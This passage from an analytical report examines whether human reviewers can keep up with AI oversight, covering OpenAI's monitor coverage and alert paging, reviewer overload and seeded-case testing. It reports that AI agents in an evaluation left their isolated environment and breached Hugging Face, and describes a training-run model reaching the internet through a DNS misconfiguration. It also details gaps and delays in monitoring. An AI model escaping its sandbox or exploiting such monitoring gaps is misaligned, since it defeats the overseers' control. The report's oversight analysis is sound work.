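Neither outlet mentions a similar random sample of what the AI reviewer dismisses. Such a sample would matter more for human oversight, because it would show people real problems that the AI reviewer had filtered out.

The post also contains the clearest evidence from OpenAI that reviewers' limited attention narrows coverage. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent the company from paging people around the clock for all the work it monitors. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Alerts from other traffic reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Human responses can therefore be delayed even though the monitors may flag all of this activity.

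If working hours were eight hours a day from Monday to Friday and alerts arrived evenly through the week, the average alert would wait about 15 hours before anyone was on duty, and one that arrived on Friday evening would wait up to 64 hours. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The Hugging Face agents were in an evaluation, not a training run. If OpenAI applies that distinction literally, a Saturday alert from a similar evaluation might not page anyone until Monday, which is hard to reconcile with the August promise that the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. However, OpenAI may count evaluations of its strongest models as frontier work. It is also developing a safeguard that pauses activity when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would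 make the hour of the alert matter much less.

People play a smaller part in monitoring customers. A version of the system monitors some outside use of the models that OpenAI considers most dangerous in cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation or notify a business customer, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. This keeps the reviewers' workload down because software or the customer makes the decision instead.

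### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested the new monitors by running the recorded activity from July through them. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the test.

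Before the replay, OpenAI had studied the incident for weeks and improved its retrospective monitoring to recognise this kind of behaviour. The replay is useful because it shows that the monitors would catch a repetition, but it is little evidence of whether they would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape.

It is also unclear which event OpenAI is counting from. According to the technical report, the agents reached the internet from the rebuilt server at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11. An alert half an hour after that first access would have given 76 hours' notice, so "more than 30" would be an odd description. OpenAI may be counting from a later escape on July 9. If so, the published result does not show whether the monitors would have reacted to the earlier access.

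A more basic limitation is that the replay tested the alert but not how responders would act on it. In June, a real alert had reached responders two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. Thirty hours is ample time to stop an evaluation if the person on duty decides to. OpenAI could test that decision by placing the June evidence among ordinary alerts, showing them to responders who do not know the case, and recording how many pause the run.

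In a real escape on September 20, a model in a training run used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reading the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

| | July 2026 | September 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to an alert | 11 days, counting from July 8 | within 15 minutes |
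| From the alert to a person reading it | not published | 3 minutes |
| From the alert to a stop | 5 hours 34 minutes before responders began stopping runs | about 2.5 hours |

Detection improved greatly. In September, the slow stage came after a person had opened the alert, so a backlog of unread alerts cannot explain the delay. The responder may have needed time to understand the case or to get authority to act, or the shutdown may have been slow. Business Today reports that the team investigated while training was still under way. The delay of two and a half hours was five times the half hour that the August rule gives responders to rule out a false positive. When OpenAI announced that rule, it was still building tools to halt evaluations quickly. Similar tools for training would speed up a slow shutdown, but they would not help responders decide sooner.

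September 20 was a Sunday, so the three-minute response is good evidence that round-the-clock paging can work for frontier training. But this is one case, and the company that ran the monitors chose to describe it. Outsiders would learn much more from the median response time over all severe alerts, with the slowest tenth shown separately.

### Percentages of different things

In March 2026, OpenAI said its monitoring of internal coding agents missed less than 0.1% of their traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The resulting 99.9% coverage figure applied only to coding traffic. ExploitGym was a research evaluation, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face could operate without a behavioural monitor and the figure could still be accurate.

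METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. They estimated that the monitoring system could have examined only 75% to 94% of what agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model did inside the company, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have escaped review between May and July.

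If the second gap came on top of the first and applied evenly, the system examined between 68% and 85% of the activity from those models. This calculation is rough because the two estimates cover overlapping but not identical traffic. It still puts the share observed, which is only the first term in the coverage chain, well below what a reader of the March figure would assume.

The outside researchers had unusual access but worked under limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public received a summary from which the company could remove sensitive material. The researchers examined the system as it stood on July 21 and did not verify later repairs. METR's first notice passed on OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards.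 METR corrected this a week later, and Diario TI reports that one repair was still in progress. The correction is small, but it illustrates why a company's assurance about a repair is weaker evidence than an outsider's test of it.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring covered frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools. If this holds in practice, it would close most of the gap in observation, but coverage does not show what share of serious problems the monitors flag. OpenAI tests the monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but has not published the detection rates.

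In March, the monitor had caught every interaction that employees independently reported, according to Blockchain News, a minor outlet whose account of OpenAI's post deserves some caution. The comparison does not establish the monitor's overall detection rate, because it excludes problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

### How much people actually read

The published figures for human review are small. Blockchain News reports that about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts needed human review over five months, and that there were none at the highest level. That is roughly 46 alerts a week, close to the 50 or so trajectories a week that Anthropic's researchers read. At 30 minutes each, the alerts would take 23 hours a week, less than one full-time reviewer's hours.

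Both numbers count what is left after software has removed most of the material, so they are little guide to how much deserved human review. Neither indicates that reviewers are overloaded. If Anthropic's 50 were everything that got through its 95% filter, the monitor would be flagging about 1,000 items a week, and the filter would be removing about 475 hours of reading, enough to occupy 16 people. A company can use filtering to protect its reviewers from overload and still have the coverage gap that overload would have caused, as the two unread job deletions showed.

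Anthropic says that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude generates more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This comes closer to describing overload than anything in OpenAI's incident report. But a bottleneck may mean only that code waits longer for review. Anthropic would have to compare catch rates before and after the increase in code to learn whether its reviewers now read less carefully.

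Enforcement counts are even less informative about reviewers. Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and its count for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million, or about 63,000 a day. At one minute per account, reviewing them would take 175 people working six hours a day, seven days a week, so software presumably makes most of these decisions. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold for a ban, and each would affect the people who handle difficult cases differently.

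None of these records gives the numbers a manager would need to diagnose overload: how long reviewers spend on each item, how many items are waiting at the end of the day, and how many planted problems reviewers find. The companies must already have some of this information, since any system that pages people can record when they open and close an alert. Publishing it would reveal much less about their security than the incident reports already have.

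### A gap in 133 million conversations

The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors affected 133 million chats. The Next Web points out that it also stopped flags from being logged, so nobody could find the missing ones later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Reading those chats by hand would have taken about 1,500 people a year, even at one minute per chat. Anthropic instead used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content.

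| Source of the high-risk transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not reported |
| Deliberate tests of the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | all 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found, at worst, a handful of conversations whose content could have both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

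The middle row is the weakest part of this check. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a role testing the safeguards would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would look like the tests that staff mostly left unread. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found none bad, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the rest could be bad, or more if the readers could not tell a real attempt from a test. Reading the other 348 could have strengthened the conclusion here, and would have taken 174 hours at 30 minutes each, or about six people for a week.

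It would not have exposed the setting. To find it, Anthropic needed somebody to send a known harmful request through each platform at regular intervals and check that a flag came back. One such test a week takes a person a few minutes and would probably have revealed the fault in May 2025.

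## Surveys, interviews and staff counts

Companies' incident reports seldom cover how tired the staff on duty were, what they had stopped reading or why their colleagues had left. Researchers have to learn these things by surveying or interviewing reviewers, or at least by counting them.

### What people who check AI output report

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang, two information management researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, describe experts who check documents that colleagues produce with generative AI. A colleague who knows how to prompt the software can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. The expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. Drafting once took about 80% of the effort and review about 20%, and Tate and Yang think these shares have reversed.

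That reversal could happen without any single report taking longer to review. If a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, review goes from 20% of the effort to 80% but still takes two hours. Reviewers are overloaded because the writer can now produce 16 reports in a working day, which would take 32 hours to review, plus time for any extra rewriting.

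Tate and Yang report that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". In the organisations they spoke to, experts had burnout and low job satisfaction, and turnover among them was high, while junior workers lost their jobs or were never hired. A senior manager at a multinational told them the company wanted to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

This evidence is thin, drawn from a panel discussion for business students and conversations with unnamed organisations. Tate and Yang don't give the number of people or organisations, explain how they chose them or cite a study with the underlying data. People also burn out in jobs that involve no AI, so these accounts cannot establish that the volume of review caused the burnout.

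A stronger study would give the same reviewers a burnout questionnaire every few months, compare the answers with logs of how much each person read, and keep following those who resign. A single survey of current staff omits everyone who has already left, so it could make a team with high turnover look healthier than it is.

### How departures feed overload

When a reviewer resigns, everyone else's workload rises at once. The team of six in the earlier queueing example can finish 12 cases an hour. If it receives eight an hour, the mean wait is about 4 minutes. With five reviewers the mean wait is about 17 minutes, and with four the team has no spare capacity, so the mean wait keeps growing. A team of six that receives 10 cases an hour has no spare capacity after one resignation.

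Hiring a replacement can reduce a team's output at first. Suppose the five remaining reviewers together finish 10 cases an hour. A recruit who handles a quarter of a normal load but takes up half of one colleague's time in training reduces the team's output to 9.5. If 10 cases still arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 20 cases per 40-hour week until the recruit speeds up.

Regular turnover also keeps a team short of trained reviewers. A team with 12 posts might have a utilisation of 83% when all of them are filled. If it loses four reviewers a year and each replacement takes six months to recruit and train, an average of two posts are vacant or held by trainees, and the other ten reviewers work at 100% utilisation. If the pressure raises departures to six a year, the average rises to three posts and utilisation reaches 111%. A manager who plans from the number of posts would miss this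 shortfall.

When experts leave, the lost skill is harder to see than the lost hours. Tate and Yang warn that their replacements may be junior colleagues, who more readily trust AI-generated content and sign it off quickly. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives this warning some support, because wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than very experienced ones. If a quick novice replaces a careful expert, the team catches a smaller share of errors, but the queue also gets shorter, which makes the next resignation look manageable.

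Tate and Yang also ask where the next generation of expert reviewers will come from if companies stop hiring junior staff. Any resulting shortage would take years to show up in workload figures.

### How many deployed agents people check

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked builders of AI agents how they keep the agents reliable. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey analysis uses 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. This study is the source of the earlier figure on how few steps most deployed agents run before a person intervenes.

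Thirty-one people answered the study's question about how they evaluated their deployed agents, and they could choose more than one method. Of these, 74% (about 23 systems) used human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. The study's best-known result, that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, comes from this question. The answers show that most of these teams had people checking outputs, but they cannot show which method a team relied on most.

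Even if those 31 systems were a random sample, the 95% range for the true share would be about 57% to 86%. But Pan and colleagues did not sample at random. They advertised the survey through an AI agent conference, a meetup, an online course and their professional networks. For the interviews, they started with teams they knew at major technology companies and then expanded to others. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

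Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. The judge scores its confidence in each output, and experts review the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives them a chance of finding mistakes the judge was confident about.

Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert review because they lacked adequate tests and were still building their own from scratch. Domain experts help write those tests and check the agent's output in the meantime. If checking takes up all their time, the tests do not get written and the need for checking continues. Such a team might do better to run the agent less for a month and finish the tests.

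Fifteen of the 20 agents can work without anyone waiting for an immediate answer, and some process requests in overnight batches. Experts who check the results may therefore start the day with a full queue even when the weekly total is modest.

Pan and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who build agents, and did not set out to measure how many hours others spend checking those agents. Their study is good evidence that organisations rely on human checking, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether the checkers are overloaded.

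### Counting safety staff

In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint reported an estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to make a count. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

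Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It counted generously, including people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). It probably also missed staff whose public profiles do not describe their work. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the resulting count is too high or too low.

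OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic argued that safety work is spread across its main teams, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. This objection is reasonable, because an engineer who reads an agent's code before it enters a shared codebase does oversight work, whatever their job title. But a company could still estimate the hours its staff spend on safety.

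An accurate headcount would not show whether reviewers are overloaded either. Suppose each reviewer has 30 hours a week for careful reading. A team of 20 with 400 hours of material to read each week has a utilisation of 67%, while a team of 100 with 4,000 hours has a utilisation of 133%. Many of the 373 presumably do research or write policies, and may never read an alert.

The share of employees who work on safety is no better a guide, because agents generate much of the material to be reviewed and a company can run more of them without hiring anyone. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers rose, which would have looked like progress on its own, but the amount of code they had to review grew much faster.

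Headcount also overstates how many people can respond to a live alert, because each person works only part of the week. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. A company with 12 trained responders spread evenly across all hours has fewer than three on duty on a Sunday morning.

### Time for tests before release

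Release testing usually has a deadline, so a shortage of time or people can lead evaluators to drop tests or rush through the results. The shortage may leave no backlog to count afterwards, because the unfinished tests no longer seem urgent once the model is released.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* refers to reports that the company's review process had become much shorter since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

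Automation can justify a shorter schedule if running the tests took most of the time, but it does not reduce the time people need to read the results. If an automated suite completes 10,000 runs overnight and 2% of them need a person's judgement, reading those 200 transcripts at 30 minutes each would take 100 hours. Four people with six productive hours a day would need just over four days. A week of testing could therefore be more than enough or far too short, depending on how many results need a reader and how many readers there are.

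By November 2026, OpenAI was describing a slower process in which it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. It also said it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient, and an internal safety group may review their decision. Delaying a release is a real sacrifice for a company with competitors, but the extra time helps only if the staff and safety group use it to examine the evidence.

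Outside testers add to the number of people doing evaluations, but they often get little time. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating of AI companies' safety practices, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its varied work with outside testers. This breadth is useful, but a company can bring in many testers and give each too few days, as SecureBio's brief access to Astra illustrates.

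The investigation of the July breach at Hugging Face faced a similar limit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days. If all three had spent six hours a day reading at 30 minutes per transcript, they would have read 216 transcripts.

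The investigators wrote in their report that, because of the volume of material, they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or lacked important details.

This is unusually direct evidence of overload in AI oversight, because the reviewers themselves named volume as the reason they read less and relied on tools they trusted less. Nobody has repeated the analysis with more people, so the number of problems they missed is unknown. Even so, the overload is a reason not to treat the investigation as a complete check on OpenAI's account.

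### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work within an AI company for weeks or months. In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to admit such assessors and give them employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

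Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public. Its six people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

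| Assessor | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Astra's biological capabilities | 4 business days |
| METR and one other researcher | The July incident | 3 people for 6 days on site |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | 6 weeks |
| Apollo Research | Attempts by models to undermine control | 6 people for 4 months |

If all six of Apollo's staff work full time, they will have about 500 person-days, nearly 30 times what the July investigators had on site. That is still not much time for some of the claims they have to check. One such claim, according to a post on the newsletter thezvi, is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If the team did nothing but read random transcripts at 30 minutes each, it could read about 6,000. Even if the readers missed nothing and found no attempts, the rate of attempts could still be as high as one in 2,000. Apollo will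 need to search for suspicious cases deliberately, and it will depend on monitoring records and software to do so.

METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

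The terms allow outside testers access they rarely get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessor needs. The post on thezvi welcomes the agreements, calling the partners credible and the investigations valuable. It also quotes Nathan Calvin, who considers the agreements a reasonable first step.

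Both nevertheless criticise how little the agreements cover, and thezvi concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings.

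Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects most to the limits on talking with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

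The Hugging Face breach supports her objection, because the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what their colleagues had already seen. An assessor who could read internal messages and speak freely to staff would be much more likely to discover that sort of failure than one who sees only transcripts and test results.

According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well, but being fired may have biased them. OpenAI reportedly fired them for improperly sharing information with an outside safety collaborator, which could make remaining employees wary of speaking to assessors.

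OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can seek formal statements about what they learn informally. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI provides such a statement or Apollo establishes the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI declined. These disclosures would let readers tell whether a gap resulted from a lack of access or a lack of time.

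In practice, the two causes overlap. If OpenAI takes a week to answer a request from Transluce, that uses up a sixth of the pilot, although the assessors can work on other things meanwhile. Wider access also gives assessors more to read. Access to Slack would help a team of six follow up a specific lead, but they could not read all of it and might have to hand much of the searching to AI agents, as the July investigators did. An assessment with the access Altman promised would therefore probably need more people as well as better terms. Repeating Apollo's assessment continuously at four companies, even at its present scope, would take 24 full-time assessors.

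## Measurements that reveal an overloaded team

A team can tell from its own records whether its reviewers are overloaded, but only if it measures the quality of review as well as the amount of work. The signs of load are utilisation, the age of the oldest waiting item, overtime and the share of items closed unread. The signs of failing review are a falling catch rate on seeded cases, more disagreement between people who read the same item independently, and more problems that others find later.

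### Why load shows first

Signs of load usually reveal an overloaded team sooner than the catch rate on seeded cases does, because every item contributes to them. Suppose a team closes 650 items a week, of which 3%, or about 20, are seeded. Its manager can see within days that the oldest item awaiting review is getting older. But to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, the team needs about 200 seeded cases from before the fall and 200 from after it, and the second 200 would take ten weeks to collect. The catch rate can also hold steady at first, because people can absorb extra work for a while by staying late.

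A heavy workload does not prove that reviewers are missing more problems, however. The mammogram specialists described earlier read 200 cases in a row without a measurable drop in the share of cancers they found. Review can also fail without any sign of overload, because reviewers who hurry keep the queue short.

| Measure | How to compute it | Possible sign of overload | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
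| Utilisation | Hours needed to read new items carefully ÷ reviewers' available hours | Stays above about 90% | A burst that will soon pass |
| Oldest item | Time since the oldest unopened item arrived | Grows every week | One item needs an absent specialist |
| Overtime | Extra hours ÷ contracted hours | Continues after a busy period | A planned release |
| Closed unread | Items closed without anyone opening the record ÷ items closed | Rises | Reviewers close duplicates together |
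| Reading time | Median time from opening an item to deciding | Falls | Shorter items or a better display |
| Override rate | Machine recommendations rejected or changed ÷ recommendations reviewed | Falls | The AI system makes fewer errors |
| Seeded catch rate | Seeded problems found ÷ seeded problems read | Falls | Harder test cases |
| Blind disagreement | Items on which two readers differ ÷ items both read | Rises | Unclear rules or more borderline items |
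| Found later | Problems others find within 90 days ÷ all problems found in those items | Rises | Others have started to look harder |

A team learns more from delays when it measures each stage separately. In the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. A shortage of reviewers lengthens the wait between flag and review. If only the wait for a fix grows, more reviewers will not help. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in the total time as an alarm. At 50 reviews a week, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although they accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency.

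The override rate is especially easy to misread. If reviewers seldom override the machine by mistake, then

override rate ≈ machine's error rate × reviewers' catch rate

If the override rate falls from 6% to 3%, the AI system may be making half as many errors, or reviewers may be missing half of the errors they used to catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, recommends comparing the override rate with a separate measurement of the machine's error rate. Seeded cases can also help distinguish the two explanations, because the team decides how many problems to plant and an improvement in the AI system cannot reduce that number.

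### Seeded cases at airports

Airports have tested seeded cases on a very large scale. Their software, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

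Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 of these events, involving 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. To test whether the scores were consistent, the researchers repeatedly split each screener's results into two halves and compared them. This gave the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences instead of chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

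kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaged over the eight half-year periods, a screener needed to see 125 projected threats for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues say 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but a score with consequences for one person should reach at least 0.8.

Few oversight teams could test individual reviewers that thoroughly. A reviewer who reads 80 transcripts a week, 2.9% of them seeded, would need almost two years to see 214 seeded cases. A team of ten could pool that many results in about nine weeks, so the team's catch rate is a more practical measure.

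The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which is good evidence that the scores reflect a real skill. But screeners detected projected threats more often than real items, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

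The scores also became less useful over time. As the average hit rate neared its maximum, screeners' results bunched together and reliability fell. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the pictures. They recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

Some projected threats look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible artefact, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the threat to a bag.

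Reviewers who recognise seeded cases can badly distort a catch rate. If they recognise a third of the seeded cases and always catch those, but catch only 70% of the rest, their overall catch rate is 80%. An oversight team risks the same distortion when it pastes a stock piece of misconduct into an unrelated transcript.

### Making test cases pass for real work

No AI company has published a comparable test of the people who review its monitors' flags, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested people who approve a coding agent's requests, which is a different job. Apollo Research, which has planted failures in agent transcripts to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. Apollo has an interest in this recommendation because it does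 this kind of work, but the gap it identifies is real.

A forensic laboratory is a closer model than an airport because its analysts work on whole cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center tests its staff. A quality team separate from the analysts prepares evidence with a known answer. It invents a suspect and an address, copies the police force's packaging and sends the evidence through the usual property room. Between 2015 and 2018, the team submitted 973 test cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 cases as tests.

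An AI company could copy most of this. Someone outside the review team would write a complete transcript in the style of ordinary agent work, run it through the same monitor as real transcripts, and ask reviewers to report any case they recognise as a test. The company could then calculate the catch rate with and without the recognised cases. The disguise matters because *Blind testing in firearms* warns that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

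The planted problems also have to be real. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flaws in experiment designs, human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the planted flaw was and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. A team that checks its seeded cases this way can discard the disputed ones and avoid counting a defensible decision as a miss.

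Omissions also belong in the test set. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions of information. Human reviewers may differ from AI reviewers, but a test set without omissions could easily overstate how well the human reviewers do.

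Even realistic planted errors may be easier to catch than the mistakes an AI system actually makes. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's own known errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. If reviewers miss 40% of the system's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the catch rate on planted errors overstates how well reviewers catch the system's own errors. Ghanem also advises keeping the test set secret and changing it regularly.

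### Blind second readings

Seeded cases contain only the problems somebody thought to plant. In a blind second reading, another reviewer checks a random sample of finished items without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the machine's.

The Houston laboratory uses blind verification in some of its firearms cases. Normally, a second examiner can see the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides them, and a manager compares the two results before the examiners discuss them.

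The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two readers disagree, but this can mislead when problems are rare. If each reader escalates 10% of items at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If reviewers agree on 91% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts used a common rubric to assess 280 runs of an AI research system without knowing how each run was configured. Their average kappa was 0.67. Some disagreement is normal among specialists, so a team needs a baseline from a quiet period before it can treat a change in kappa as a warning.

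When two reviewers disagree, a third has to settle the item, because the disagreement does not show who was wrong. Agreement can also be misleading, since two exhausted reviewers who approve everything never disagree. The second reviewer should therefore have plenty of time.

A second reading also gives a rough estimate of the share of real problems a reader catches. Suppose two readers each find 30 confirmed problems in the same sample, and 20 are the same. The first reader caught 20 of the second reader's 30, or 67%. If their misses were independent, the sample contained about 45 problems, and both readers missed about five of them. The true catch rate is probably lower, because some problems are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

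### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a manager compares a team's records from spring and autumn. The team began using seeded cases only in the autumn.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Items closed per week | 500 | 650 |
| Median reading time | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Override rate | 6% | 3% |
| Seeded cases caught | not measured | 40 of 50 |

The team closes 30% more items, but its weekly reading time seems to have fallen from 100 hours to about 76, assuming the medians are close to the averages. Reviewers may have lost hours to other duties, they may be hurrying, or the items may have become easier. Records of overtime, arrivals and the age of the oldest item would help narrow down the cause.

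Weekly overrides have fallen from 30 to about 20. If the only change had been 150 extra harmless items, overrides would have stayed at 30, so either the AI system now makes fewer errors or reviewers miss more of them.

If missed errors explained the whole fall in the override rate, the catch rate would have halved, to 50% or lower. But the team caught 80% of its seeded cases, with a 95% range of about 67% to 89%. So the AI system's error rate must have fallen, provided the seeded cases are as hard as real errors and nearly all overrides are correct. This conclusion is less secure if the seeded cases are much easier than real errors, as the airport's projections seem to have been.

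The manager still cannot tell whether reviewers have become worse, because nobody measured their catch rate in the spring. The autumn figures are compatible with opposite answers:

| Assumed catch rate in spring | Errors missed per week in spring | Errors missed per week in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 4.9 |

In the first case, three times as many errors get through even though the AI system has improved. In the second, the team is doing better in every respect.

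Reading times can fall because reviewers are skipping checks or because a clearer display lets them work faster, so a drop alone doesn't show that a team is overloaded. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer, which caught all the seeded defects when it could look up nine figures but only 48% when it could look up three. People who skip checks to save time might miss as many defects, while a clearer display might save time without any loss in detection.

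An experiment could show whether the current pace makes reviewers miss cases. For about eight weeks, the manager would randomly assign items either to the usual queue or to sessions in which reviewers have at least 12 minutes per item and no target. About 75 new seeded cases in each group would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 95% and 80%. If reviewers catch clearly more in the unhurried sessions, the pace is causing misses. If they catch about 80% in both, the manager should look at training and instructions before hiring anyone.

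### Mapping what nobody has examined

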